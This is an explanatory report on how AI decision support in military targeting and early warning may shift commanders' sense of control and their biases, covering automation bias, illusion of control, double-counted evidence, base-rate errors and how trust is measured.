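# Whether AI decision support changes military commanders' sense of control and bias

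## What military decision support systems do, and what control and bias mean

A military decision support system is software that analyses information and offers assessments or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces have used such software for decades. Older systems follow fixed rules. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, for example, always gives the same answer for the same input. Newer systems use machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in large collections of data, and some recent products add a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) groups the uses into description (organising and presenting data already gathered), prediction (forecasting what may happen, with probabilities) and prescription (recommending what to do), though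 one product may do all three.

The software is widely used. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that it had 20,000 active users by 2025 and that every US combatant command, the top-level headquarters that run American operations, held licences for it by early 2026. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026) recounts that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI tools to synthesise intelligence, help rank targets and build strike packages.

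Governments often promise that these systems will make commanders less biased and give them more control over events. A commander who believes this too readily may act more boldly in a crisis than the facts justify, and one who rejects it may ignore good information. But "control" and "bias" each cover several things, and a system can improve one while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

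### One decision, step by step

Suppose a drone over a tense border films six covered trucks in a wood. A headquarters has to work out whether the trucks carry missiles and, if so, what to do.

The film arrives along with radar tracks, satellite pictures, intercepted calls, weather reports and position reports from friendly units. Analysts used to search such film by eye. Software now picks out shapes that resemble vehicles and points analysts to them. If it misses the trucks, the later steps may never deal with them.

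The next task is fusion, which means joining separate reports about the same thing into one picture. In air operations, staffs have done much of the related work in Excel and PowerPoint. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how aircraft can end up bombing a site that new information has moved to the no-strike list, because a planner is working from last night's copy. A shared database that updates for everyone removes much of that danger, and this is one of the more convincing ways software can give a commander more control.

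Analysts then assess the threat and, if they think it warrants action, nominate a target. Under NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, they must establish what the thing is, where it is, what it does and why it matters. It stays on a candidate list until the staff validates it, after which it can go onto a joint target list (or a restricted one) and be weighed against other targets for nomination. Even a listed target needs a separate legal assessment to establish whether an attack would be lawful. Software supports this process by matching the trucks against known launchers, proposing entries for the list and ranking them, and it may also make predictions. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, point out how much the wording on the screen matters. A statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same three indicators is more informative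 than the prophecy "There is a 90% chance of an uprising", because it shows what the figure is based on. It also prompts the reader to ask how many cases there were and whether this one resembles them.

The staff now prepares courses of action, the options it will put before the commander: strike the trucks, block the road, move friendly units out of range, send a warning, or keep watching. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a US Army handbook, describes how the staff receives and analyzes the mission, then develops, analyzes and compares courses of action. To analyze them, the staff plays each option against the enemy's likely replies in a wargame, a structured simulation of conflict in which players make decisions and face their consequences. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, says the purpose of the procedure is to create the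 conditions "for commanders to make effective decisions".

Experimental programs such as COA-GPT can generate several courses of action for the staff to consider, which saves time. But according to an essay on campaign planning in the defence journal War on the Rocks, AI-made plans let "unresolved choices hide behind orderly structure". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to be very good at another planning task, allocating aircraft to missions, because parcel companies solve much the same scheduling problem every day. They think it is unlikely to be reliable at weaponeering, the matching of weapons and tactics to a particular target, which still takes experienced people.

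Finally, the commander chooses. After a human approves a strike, Maven can send the target data and the fire order directly to an artillery unit. The staff then assesses the result, and the cycle begins again.

A US Joint Chiefs of Staff guide for students divides targeting into six phases: objectives, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, execution and assessment. The commander sets the objectives in the first phase and makes the decision in the fourth. By then, the staff and its software have determined what counts as a target, how urgent it looks and which responses seem possible.

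### Control over what?

Perceived control is how far a commander believes they direct their own decisions, their forces and the course of a crisis. Actual control is how far the commander's informed judgement determines what happens. Both differ from authority, which a signature on an order proves. For example, a commander who approves forty targets in ten minutes has full authority over all of them but has probably judged very few.

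Control over one's own judgement is the kind of control that is easiest to lose without noticing. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* describes people who keep the authority to decide while the system's "ranking, framing, and narrowing" of information constrains what they can independently judge. As a rough test, the order of the facts partly determined the decision if the commander would have chosen differently had the same facts appeared in another, equally defensible order.

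Commanders have control over their own forces when units receive the order, can carry it out, and do what the commander meant. Headquarters often have incomplete information about this. US Army ammunition reports are reputed to be incomplete, and a squadron may keep the record of which pilots can fire which missile in its own files, where no central planning tool can find it. Better data would help a great deal. The US Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* also argues that AI can strengthen mission command, the practice of telling subordinates the intent and leaving the method to them, by giving each leader only the information they need at the time.

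In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) cites the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz's point that each side's actions provoke reactions from the other that neither can predict with certainty. He also cites Leo Tolstoy's comparison of war with chess, where the player, unlike a commander in war, sees the whole board and plays by fixed rules.

More data does not solve this problem, and Probasco and colleagues use a coin to explain why. If a fair coin is tossed 10,000 times, the estimated chance of heads will usually fall within one percentage point of 50% (the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or half a point), but the next toss is still as uncertain as the first. An opposing general is harder to forecast than a coin, because the general can guess what the software will predict and do something else.

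A commander who misjudges the other side's response can cause inadvertent escalation or weaken crisis stability. *Inadvertent escalation* occurs when a conflict intensifies because one side took steps whose effect on the other it did not intend or foresee. For example, a commander hits the trucks to stop a rocket attack, and the other government mistakes the strike for the start of a campaign against its nuclear forces. *Crisis stability* is a condition in which neither side in a crisis sees an advantage in striking first. For example, two neighbours can both safely wait if their missiles are too well hidden to destroy in one strike.

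### Where bias comes from

In this report, bias means error that tends in one direction, as when an analyst nearly always overestimates enemy strength. An analyst who overestimates it as often as they underestimate it is inaccurate but not biased.

Some bias comes from the person using the system. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists confirmation bias (favouring evidence for existing beliefs) and recency bias (giving too much weight to the latest events) among the human tendencies that a system's output may affect, especially under stress.

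Some bias comes from the group. Probasco and colleagues describe organisations that see a tool speed up part of the work, assume that all of it can go faster, and press commanders to "do more with less". Decisions can then become hasty even if nobody in the headquarters has poor judgement.

Bias also comes from the system's data and design. An image classifier trained to recognise tanks in European winters may fail in a desert. A sensor that sends far more reports than the others can make its sector look like the main area of fighting. Enemies bias the data deliberately when they hide their forces or plant decoys. Designers add their own biases when they choose what the software ranks highly and the confidence level at which it raises an alarm.

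These sources reinforce one another. Under Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War, the military measured progress by counting enemy dead. Gallitelli recounts that units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors. Pressure within the organisation therefore introduced errors into the data, and charts made the false figures look exact. A later study found that only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure. Software trained on those figures would have learned the exaggeration, so its output would have been biased even if no human had altered it.

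A commander can therefore overestimate or underestimate the software's bias. Suppose tired analysts flag 30 of 100 harmless convoys as hostile, and the software flags 10. A commander who thinks the software raises more false alarms than the analysts is wrong, and will cause needless alerts by overruling it. On unfamiliar terrain, the same software might flag 50, and a commander who thinks it is neutral would be underestimating its bias.

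### Trusting the machine too much, too little or for the wrong reason

*Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong output. For example, an officer nominates trucks as targets because the software labels them as launchers, despite having a clear photograph showing that they are field kitchens. It also leads to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a watch officer ignores a sentry's report of a real launcher on the road because nothing has appeared on the screen.

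*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite fault, giving a machine's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. An example is a commander who ignores a launch detector after one false alarm, even though it has a better record than the staff's analysts.

*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with the system's reliability. A commander with calibrated trust relies on the detector in open country, where it did well in tests, but asks for a second source when the trucks are under trees, where it did badly. The confidence score on the screen is a poor substitute for knowing how the detector performed in tests because, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note, classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence.

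*Selective trust* is accepting a system's output when it agrees with one's view and dismissing it when it does not. For example, a general who expects an attack might take the software's warning of one seriously, but blame a glitch when it later reports that the enemy trucks have left.

Observers can easily mistake selective trust for calibrated trust, since in both cases the commander accepts some advice and rejects the rest. If a system is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a commander accepts 70 of its answers because they fit a prior opinion unrelated to the truth, the commander will on average accept 49 right answers and reject 9 wrong ones, and so be correct 58 times. Accepting every answer would have given 70 correct, so the commander made the results worse even though the acceptance rate matched the system's accuracy.

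### Perceived and actual control

*Illusion of control* is the belief that one can influence events more than one actually can. For example, a commander might order a single "limited" strike, certain that the enemy will see it as limited, when the enemy's response depends on a dispute within its cabinet that no sensor can detect. This illusion is one of four possible combinations of believed and actual control.

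| | High actual control | Low actual control |
|---|---|---|
| **High perceived control** | Justified confidence. The commander questions the target list and changes it, and the units carry out the change. | Illusion of control. The commander approves a list that the software's ranking has largely settled, and believes that the choice was free. |
| **Low perceived control** | Needless doubt. The commander's questions do change the outcome, but the commander feels like a passenger and may hesitate or discard sound advice. | Recognised loss of control. The commander knows that events are outrunning the staff, and can ask for time, more reports or a line to the other side. |

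The top right cell is the dangerous one because a commander under an illusion of control doesn't see a reason to slow down. Software can move a commander into that cell even when it works correctly, because a tidier map and more options can raise perceived control while actual control stays the same. A commander can also be in different cells at once, for example by being rightly confident about where the friendly battalions are but wrongly confident about what the enemy will do when those battalions move.

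### The promise and the doubt

The boldest promise comes from a Russian statement that predicts "near-absolute impartiality in political and military decisions" and the end of uncertainty in assessing a situation. Probasco and colleagues reproduce it from a 2023 bibliography of Russian thinking on AI. American officials promise speed with humans in charge. In its AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026) says it wants AI agents, programs that carry out chains of tasks, to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises commanders options "within seconds" and says they "remain in charge of every decision". Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final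 decisions on what to shoot".

Sceptics mostly accept that a human will give final approval, but they doubt how much that approval will mean. Nadibaidze and colleagues raise the concern that decision-makers could become "rubber stamps". The issue in a War on the Rocks essay on targeting is whether commanders keep "meaningful authority" over how the software's priorities are formed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Probasco and colleagues say that nobody can eliminate uncertainty in most real settings, contrary to the Russian hope of doing so.

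People who support using decision support software often have doubts about it too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the US military to adopt far more of it, but the risks they list include weaker critical thinking, automation bias, less cross-checking, and pressure from above to cut the time and people needed for hard judgements.

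## Theory: how AI advice could change a commander's confidence, and how misplaced confidence could lead to escalation

Critics of decision support software think that it makes commanders more confident than the facts warrant, and that this overconfidence makes a crisis more dangerous. Psychologists and economists have studied overconfidence for fifty years, though mostly in lottery players, students and doctors rather than generals. The argument that overconfidence leads to escalation relies more on probability theory, whose calculations readers can check.

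### Numbers and graphics read as objectivity

If an analyst thinks the six covered trucks carry missiles, the commander can weigh that opinion against what they know of the analyst, who may have got the last two convoys wrong. An image classifier instead shows a red box around the trucks, labelled "launcher, 87%". The software's designers made judgements too, but they made them months ago and the commander never meets them, so the figure looks like a measurement. People tend to check measurements less than opinions, so the commander asks fewer questions and ends up more confident, with no more evidence than the analyst had.

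*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a European Leadership Network workshop where participants worried that charts and figures could lend "an illusion of rigour and precision". *Human cognitive biases present in Artificial Intelligence* cites several studies suggesting that people consider algorithms more objective and neutral than humans.

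The effect doesn't always appear. In the police experiment *Artificial fairness?*, participants were just as likely to consider an officer's decision unbiased whether or not an algorithm was involved. They did rate decisions as less biased when the outcome was good. A headquarters may therefore wrongly come to see a system as neutral if its advice turns out well by luck in the first week of a war.

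### Choosing from a machine-made list

*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) gave the illusion its name. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes Langer's best-known experiment, a lottery in which office workers bought $1 tickets. Some chose their own ticket and others were given one. Before the draw, Langer asked each worker how much they would sell their ticket back for. Those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the rest, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

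Another of Langer's experiments is closer to staff work. Some participants learned their three lottery numbers over several days, and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to swap each ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers over several days, 64% kept the old ticket, compared with 32% of the others. A staff that has spent a week refining a plan might also be reluctant to swap it for a better one.

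Langer named four conditions that bring on the illusion of control: choice, involvement, competition and familiarity. All four are present when a commander picks a course of action, because the commander makes the choice, has followed the planning, faces an opponent and knows the software.

But Langer's result on choice has not replicated well. *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, cites a 1995 article by Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber, who tried and failed four times to reproduce this kind of result. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In the first nine, participants either chose or were given dice numbers, roulette colours or identical-looking chocolates, and those who chose felt no more likely to get a good result. In some later experiments, which hid a prize in one of several boxes, a minority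 of choosers did rate their own box as the most likely to hold it. Asking them before and after the choice showed that they had already favoured that box when they picked it.

The stakes in these experiments were tiny, in one case a 20-cent bonus. Klusowski and colleagues kept the prize small because earlier research had found the illusion of control more often with small stakes than with large ones. If that pattern holds, a general deciding on a strike should be less prone to the illusion than a lottery player.

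Critics of military software, however, need only assume that a commander overlooks options missing from the list, which is a weaker claim than the strong form of Langer's. For example, a headquarters might have twelve sensible ways to deal with the trucks, while the software offers three, all of them strikes. The commander compares the three carefully and freely picks the best, but the software has already excluded sending a warning or waiting for another drone pass. Lottery studies can't test this, because all the tickets have the same odds and a player loses nothing when one is missing. The boxes do suggest a possible source of some of the confidence. A commander who already believes that the enemy backs down when hit will find an option on the list that fits this belief, now presented with arrows, timings and a score.

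### Agreement counted as independent confirmation

Suppose the commander thinks there is a 20% chance that the trucks carry missiles. In odds, that is 1:4, one chance for and four against. Then a signals unit intercepts a phone call about "long loads". Such a call is three times likelier if the trucks carry missiles than if they don't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, multiplies the odds by that ratio:

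1:4 × 3 = 3:4, which is 3 ÷ (3 + 4) = 43%

The staff enters the call into the decision support system, and an hour later the system rates the convoy as a probable missile unit. The commander takes this as a second piece of evidence, as strong as the call, and multiplies by three again:

3:4 × 3 = 9:4, which is 9 ÷ (9 + 4) = 69%

No new evidence arrived in that hour, so the correct probability is still 43%. The other 26 points come from counting one phone call twice. If an intelligence summary repeated both items, a careless reader who counted it as new evidence would reach odds of 27:4, or 87%.

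Real systems usually add new evidence, which makes it harder to spot that the call is being counted twice. Suppose the software also used a radar track, unconnected with the call, that is 1.5 times as likely if the missiles are there as if they are not. Its overall assessment then has a ratio of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The commander has already taken the call into account, so the current odds of 3:4 should be multiplied only by 1.5, which gives 4.5:4, or 53%. Multiplying by the full 4.5 gives 77%.

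Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people make this mistake even when they have the information to avoid it. They paid participants to estimate how many items an imaginary container held, using guesses from four computers of equal quality. In one round the guesses were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Some participants saw those four numbers, while others saw the 12 and then its average with each of the other guesses (10.5, 11 and 6). The instructions explained how these numbers were calculated, so participants could work out the original guesses. Someone who simply averaged the four numbers in the second version would answer 9.88, because the 12 was also used to calculate the other three.

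Most participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiments either corrected for the overlap completely or hardly noticed it. Slightly higher pay made them take longer but didn't clearly improve their answers. The mistake nearly vanished when the problem had only two messages, and most participants also got it right after seeing the overlapping and independent versions side by side. So people can do the arithmetic but fail to notice the overlap. It is easy to miss in a headquarters that fuses hundreds of reports, but a display that lists the reports behind each assessment might prevent many of these mistakes.

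Experts make the mistake too. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. The predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, though both were based on the same X-rays.

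A commander who gives the AI's advice too little weight can still double count the evidence they share with it. Agarwal and colleagues show that a person who only underweights the AI still does better with it than without it, whereas a person who ignores the overlap can do worse. In the truck example, one can model a sceptical commander as taking the square root of the software's ratio before using it. The odds become 3:4 × √3, a probability of 57%, although a repeated phone call should leave the probability at 43%.

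### Speed felt as mastery

If AI cuts the time a staff needs to prepare an option from six hours to six minutes, the staff can react sooner to what the enemy does. This becomes a problem if the commander mistakes that speed for greater control over the enemy's actions.

Suppose an enemy battery changes position now and then for reasons unrelated to the commander's orders. If the commander issues an order every two hours, about one move in twelve will come within ten minutes after an order, and the commander will probably think nothing of it. If fast software lets a commander issue an order every ten minutes, every move will come that soon after an order. The battery behaves the same way in both cases, but the second commander repeatedly gives an order and then sees the enemy move.

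The nearest evidence comes from gambling. Clark and Wohl describe the "stopper" button on slot machines, which lets a player brake the spinning reels. The machine has already fixed the result by then, but many gamblers who win after pressing the button feel that they caused the win. In learning experiments, people who act often and see frequent good outcomes are also more inclined to believe that their actions work. Early successes have a similar effect. Officers might respond to a fast planning tool in the same way, but this is only a plausible guess. Instructions to think analytically weakened the illusion of control in the laboratory, so it might help to assign one staff officer to ask what the enemy would have done anyway.

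### Blindness to one's own bias

Research on the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in other people but not in oneself, suggests that commanders often won't notice these effects and so won't correct for them. *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* reports the blind spot across cultures and in high-stakes work such as medicine, investing and law. Vanity is one cause. Another is that people judge others by their actions but judge themselves by looking inward, where they find only honest intentions.

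People also misjudge how much machines influence them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes experiments in which people worked with an accurate algorithm, a biased one and a noisy one. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the biased algorithm increased their bias as much as the accurate one increased their accuracy. A commander who says "I looked at the recommendation, but I made up my own mind" may be sincere and still wrong, so such statements are poor evidence of actual control.

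### A rare attack and a good alarm

People can make a different mistake with missile warnings, even when the system is excellent. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given occasion is 0.1%. The system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of occasions without one. When an alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is about 9%.

Many people would say 99%. To see why that is wrong, imagine 100,000 such occasions. An attack is under way on 100 of them, and the system catches 99. On the other 99,900 nothing is happening, but 1% of them produce an alarm anyway, which makes 999 false ones. There are 1,098 alarms in total, and 99 are real:

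99 ÷ (99 + 999) = 9%

If there is an attack, the chance of an alarm is 99%. But the commander needs to know how likely an attack is once the alarm has sounded, and here that chance is about 9%.

The same arithmetic applies to target searches. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that a flag becomes unreliable once the expected number of false flags approaches the expected number of true ones. If 10 launchers are hiding among 20,000 trucks, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate will typically flag 9 or 10 launchers and about 200 harmless trucks. Stricter criteria quickly reduce the false flags but also miss more launchers.

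An alarm can still be right, and it is more likely to be right when the risk of attack was already higher. If a crisis has really raised the chance of an attack from 0.1% to 5%, the same alarm means an 84% chance. The error rates matter just as much. If the false-alarm rate in the original example were 0.1% instead of 1%, the chance of an attack would be 50% rather than 9%. But nobody can measure these rates well for an event that has hardly any precedents. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that such probabilities may be "fuzzy" because the evidence behind them is thin.

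A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If a satellite raises an alarm and a radar with the same error rates does too, the chance of an attack rises from 9% to 91%. If the radar detects nothing, the chance falls back to 0.1%. But an AI assessment that only reprocesses the satellite's data leaves the chance at 9%. A commander who counts that assessment as a second sensor will wrongly put the chance at 91%, even though only one sensor has raised an alarm.

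### When striking looks worthwhile

Whether 9% is a lot depends on what the commander might do in response. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is real. Let *F* be the harm from striking when there was no attack, and so starting a war by mistake. Let *M* be the harm from waiting when the attack is real, such as losing forces on the ground. Both *F* and *M* count only the harm beyond what the right decision would have caused.

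Striking is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Waiting is a mistake with probability *p*, and its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Striking looks better when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Agarwal and colleagues apply the same rule to a doctor weighing a false diagnosis against a missed one, and *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* applies a related test to military deterrence. If a mistaken strike is four times as bad as a missed attack, the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. A commander who correctly reads the alarm as a 9% chance of an attack waits, but one who misreads it as 99% strikes.

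| Cost of a mistaken strike compared with a missed attack | Threshold for striking | Decision at 9% | Decision at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One twentieth as bad | 4.8% | Strike | Strike |
| One tenth as bad | 9.1% | Wait, just barely | Strike |
| Equally bad | 50% | Wait | Strike |
| Four times as bad | 80% | Wait | Strike |
| 200 times as bad | 99.5% | Wait | Wait |

The misreading changes the decision for a wide range of leaders, from one who thinks a missed attack is ten times worse than a mistaken war to one who thinks a mistaken war is almost a hundred times worse than a missed attack. Outside that range, it makes no difference. A leader who fears a surprise attack enough would strike even after correctly reading the probability as 9%, so better statistics wouldn't prevent the strike.

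The formula covers only two choices, but a real headquarters can also disperse its aircraft, call the other side or wait ten minutes for more radar data. Precautions that do little harm if the alarm is false are justified even when an attack is unlikely. If a missed attack would do 100 times as much harm as a false alert, raising the alert makes sense whenever the chance of attack is above about 1%. An alarm that implies a 9% chance of attack is therefore a strong reason to move the aircraft but a very poor reason to launch a strike with them.

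### From misplaced confidence to escalation

Misplaced confidence could most simply lead to escalation when a commander makes a bold move, believing they can keep it limited. Suppose a strike on a rival's trucks gains 1 if the rival absorbs it and loses 9 if war follows. The strike is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 10%. Software trained on past border clashes estimates that chance at 5%, but the true figure is 20% because the rival's cabinet has just promised to answer the next attack. The commander trusts the estimate and orders the strike, although its expected value is negative. Participants in the workshop that Pogrebna and Paul describe feared that a low predicted chance of conflict would tempt leaders into riskier choices, though this was an informed opinion rather than an observation of leaders doing so. The danger also grows with repeated strikes. Three strikes that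 each carry an independent 5% risk of war carry a combined risk of about 14%, and each one may make the next harder to call off.

False warnings can lead to escalation more directly. If software processes the same data that triggered an alarm and also indicates an attack, the commander may mistake this for independent confirmation and become confident enough to strike. Time pressure makes this more likely, because the commander may not have the minutes needed to check whether the two assessments share a source. An essay in War on the Rocks quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that early warning reduces the decision-maker's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis by Marsh, a US naval officer, modelled the American missile warning system and found accidental war significantly more likely under a launch-on-warning policy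 than under launch-under-attack. Richter and Tom write in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that China's early warning posture probably lacks dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming an attack with two physically different kinds of sensor. They also describe Chinese interest in fusing data from different sensors and optimism that AI can distinguish real warnings from false ones. Fusion could supply the missing second source if the sensors are independent, but better analysis of one sensor's data could not.

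A commander can also escalate by ignoring good news. If an independent detector gives an alarm for 75% of real launchers and 25% of harmless trucks, an alarm should raise the earlier 20% belief about the trucks to 43%, and no alarm should lower it to 8%. A commander with selective trust accepts the alarms but dismisses their absence, so their belief either rises to 43% or stays at 20%. Over many such convoys, their estimates of the chance of missiles will average 28%, though only 20% of the convoys have any. The detector is unbiased, so this overestimate comes entirely from the commander's selective trust.

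It is an open question how common such selective trust is among officers. In a hiring experiment, *Michael is better than Mehmet* found evidence of both automation bias and selective use of advice, so the two can occur in the same group of users. In a crisis, selective trust would do the most harm if it led an officer to reject a correct all-clear that could have ended an alert.

Finally, a commander may misjudge the rival's AI. One who overrates it might pull back a single battalion as a gesture, expecting the rival's software to detect it, but the move goes unnoticed. One who underrates it might probe a border with aircraft, expecting a slow response, and set off a fast one. Uncertainty alone can also be harmful, because probing is a natural way to find out what the rival has. In the wargames in *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS),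 players who didn't know how far a rival relied on AI tested it more and later chose harder conventional strikes. CSIS also warns against blinding a rival's networks, since that might trigger an automated launch system like the Soviet "dead hand".

### The case that better information steadies a crisis

Many scholars of deterrence see a crisis as a kind of bargaining in which each side tries to judge the other's strength and resolve. The less they know, the harder restraint becomes. CSIS therefore argues that algorithms should support deterrence by reducing uncertainty, even though they cannot eliminate it. It criticizes writers on "flash wars" for tending to leave out this benefit.

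According to decision theory, extra free information can't, on average, worsen the decisions of someone who updates their beliefs correctly, since they could always ignore it. On this view, every danger described so far is a fault in how people use the software, and training or better displays might fix it.

Software might even correct the rare-event mistake. CSIS points out that wars are rare and surges in reconnaissance are common, so a model trained on past cases would be unlikely to classify a surge as the start of a war. A well-built model has this base rate in its data, which a frightened staff may forget. But a model that assigns war a very low probability will also be slow to detect a real one.

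*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models an analyst who must repeatedly decide whether to issue an alert or wait for another signal. The analyst updates the probability of each stage of an enemy's preparations, projects when an attack might come, and compares that with the lead time the defenders need. Waiting is useful in this model because the next signal may change the estimate, but it becomes harmful once the lead time runs short. Software that detects preparations an hour earlier gives the analyst an extra hour to look for independent evidence.

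One application of the model is to Pearl Harbor, the Japanese surprise attack of December 1941. The Japanese fleet had gone silent on the radio, and American analysts misinterpreted the silence. In the model, that silence carries considerable information. The probability of any particular attack remained fairly low, but the consequences were so grave that a warning could still have been valuable. This illustrates the 1% threshold for precautions, and it is probably the best argument for reporting low probabilities honestly, because they can justify preparing for an attack without justifying a strike.

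AI may also help people see their own biases. In experiments reported in *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), participants noticed more bias in decisions, and were more likely to correct it, when the decisions were attributed to an algorithm rather than to themselves. According to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, the effect held even when the researchers showed people their own ratings and falsely attributed them to an algorithm. A headquarters could use this effect openly by training a model on a commander's past decisions and letting the commander criticise the model. A system could also show the assumptions behind a forecast, or add a course of action that nobody on the staff had proposed. Pogrebna and Paul call AI a "bias modulator" that can strengthen or weaken human tendencies depending on how people use it.

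The stabilising argument is weaker when a rival can react, because the result about free information covers one person deciding in a world that doesn't. Software that reveals a rival's peaceful intentions calms both sides. But if it finds the rival's hidden missiles, it may leave its owner better informed and the rival terrified of losing them. Better information can therefore reduce one side's errors and still damage crisis stability.

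### What would count as evidence

Researchers could test much of this disagreement. For example, they could give two groups of officers the same evidence, one as plain text and the other as a scored assessment with charts. If the charts raised officers' confidence but not their accuracy, that would support the critics, whereas a rise in both would support those who expect better information to help.

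Double counting is just as easy to test. A researcher could tell some officers that the software used only the intercepted call they have already read, and tell others that it used a separate radar track. Belief should rise only in the radar group, so an equal rise in both groups would show that officers are counting the call twice. To test the effect of a machine-made list of options, the researcher could leave out the best option and see how many officers ask for it. To test for selective trust, the researcher could compare how much officers change their beliefs after an alarm and after an equally informative all-clear.

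Testing whether confidence changes what people do is harder. The critics' account predicts that officers with AI support will take more irreversible steps at the same actual level of risk, and that those who feel most in control will take the most. The opposing account predicts that officers with AI support will wait more, take more easy precautions and ask for a second source more often. Officers may also feel more in control with AI but act no more boldly, in which case the critics would be right about its psychological effect but wrong that it leads to escalation.

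## How researchers measure trust, bias and the sense of control

Researchers can't observe trust, bias or a sense of control directly, so they ask officers about them, record what officers do with a system's advice, or infer the sense of control from an indirect measure, such as how long a short delay seems to last. These methods can give different results for the same person. An officer might rate a launch detector 2 out of 5 for trust and still accept nearly all its alerts because there is no time to check them.

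### Trust questionnaires

The US defence department set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023. As part of that effort, an Army laboratory has been writing a trust questionnaire for soldiers who use AI-enabled weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that the laboratory studied 114 soldiers at six events, including a table-top exercise, a virtual battlefield, mock combat between units and live firing. It chose to write its own questions because existing trust scales were based mostly on data from civilians, or from young personnel with little operational experience.

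The soldiers compared AI with a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier, in tasks where a mistake could kill someone. The tasks included staying concealed, avoiding friendly fire, giving covering fire, guarding a flank, and carrying out kill orders without close supervision. The soldiers answered on scales from 1 to 5, marked statements true or false, and explained their views in short written answers.

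The laboratory then checked the questionnaire with factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people answer in similar ways. One group was about whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another was about its negligence or danger, and a third was about how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained favourable questions about trust, but the answers ran in the opposite direction from what the team expected. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", partly because some questions were confusing or covered two things at once.

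Most of the soldiers judged armed drones and four-legged robots. In the event closest to decision support, 23 soldiers filled in questionnaires about a robot and AI-enabled mission planning systems. To find out whether trust is calibrated, researchers also need to know how reliable the machine was. At the live firing, the team put 18 soldiers into three groups whose drones performed with differing success, so the groups should have given different ratings if their trust was calibrated. The exercise ended when all three drones broke. The team was still analysing its data when it published, so the project has so far produced a draft instrument but no finding on whether soldiers trust AI too much.

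Even a good trust questionnaire measures only people's attitudes toward a system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and warn that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on a system when they should. People can rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them, or give it a low rating but use it because they have no choice.

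People may also blame the wrong AI system when they rate their trust. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 video game players commanded a naval force with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. The players saw the final result only after several decisions, and often blamed an adviser or a decision that hadn't caused the failure. A commander's trust rating after a week of poor results might be misdirected in the same way.

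### Confidence compared with accuracy

Researchers can measure overconfidence if they know the right answers. They ask people how sure they are of each answer and calculate

confidence gap = average stated confidence − share of answers that are correct

Suppose officers working alone are 70% sure of their answers on average and get 65% right, so their confidence exceeds their accuracy by 5 percentage points. With software, they are 85% sure and get 75% right, a gap of 10 points. The software has made them more accurate but also more overconfident, so researchers need to measure both effects.

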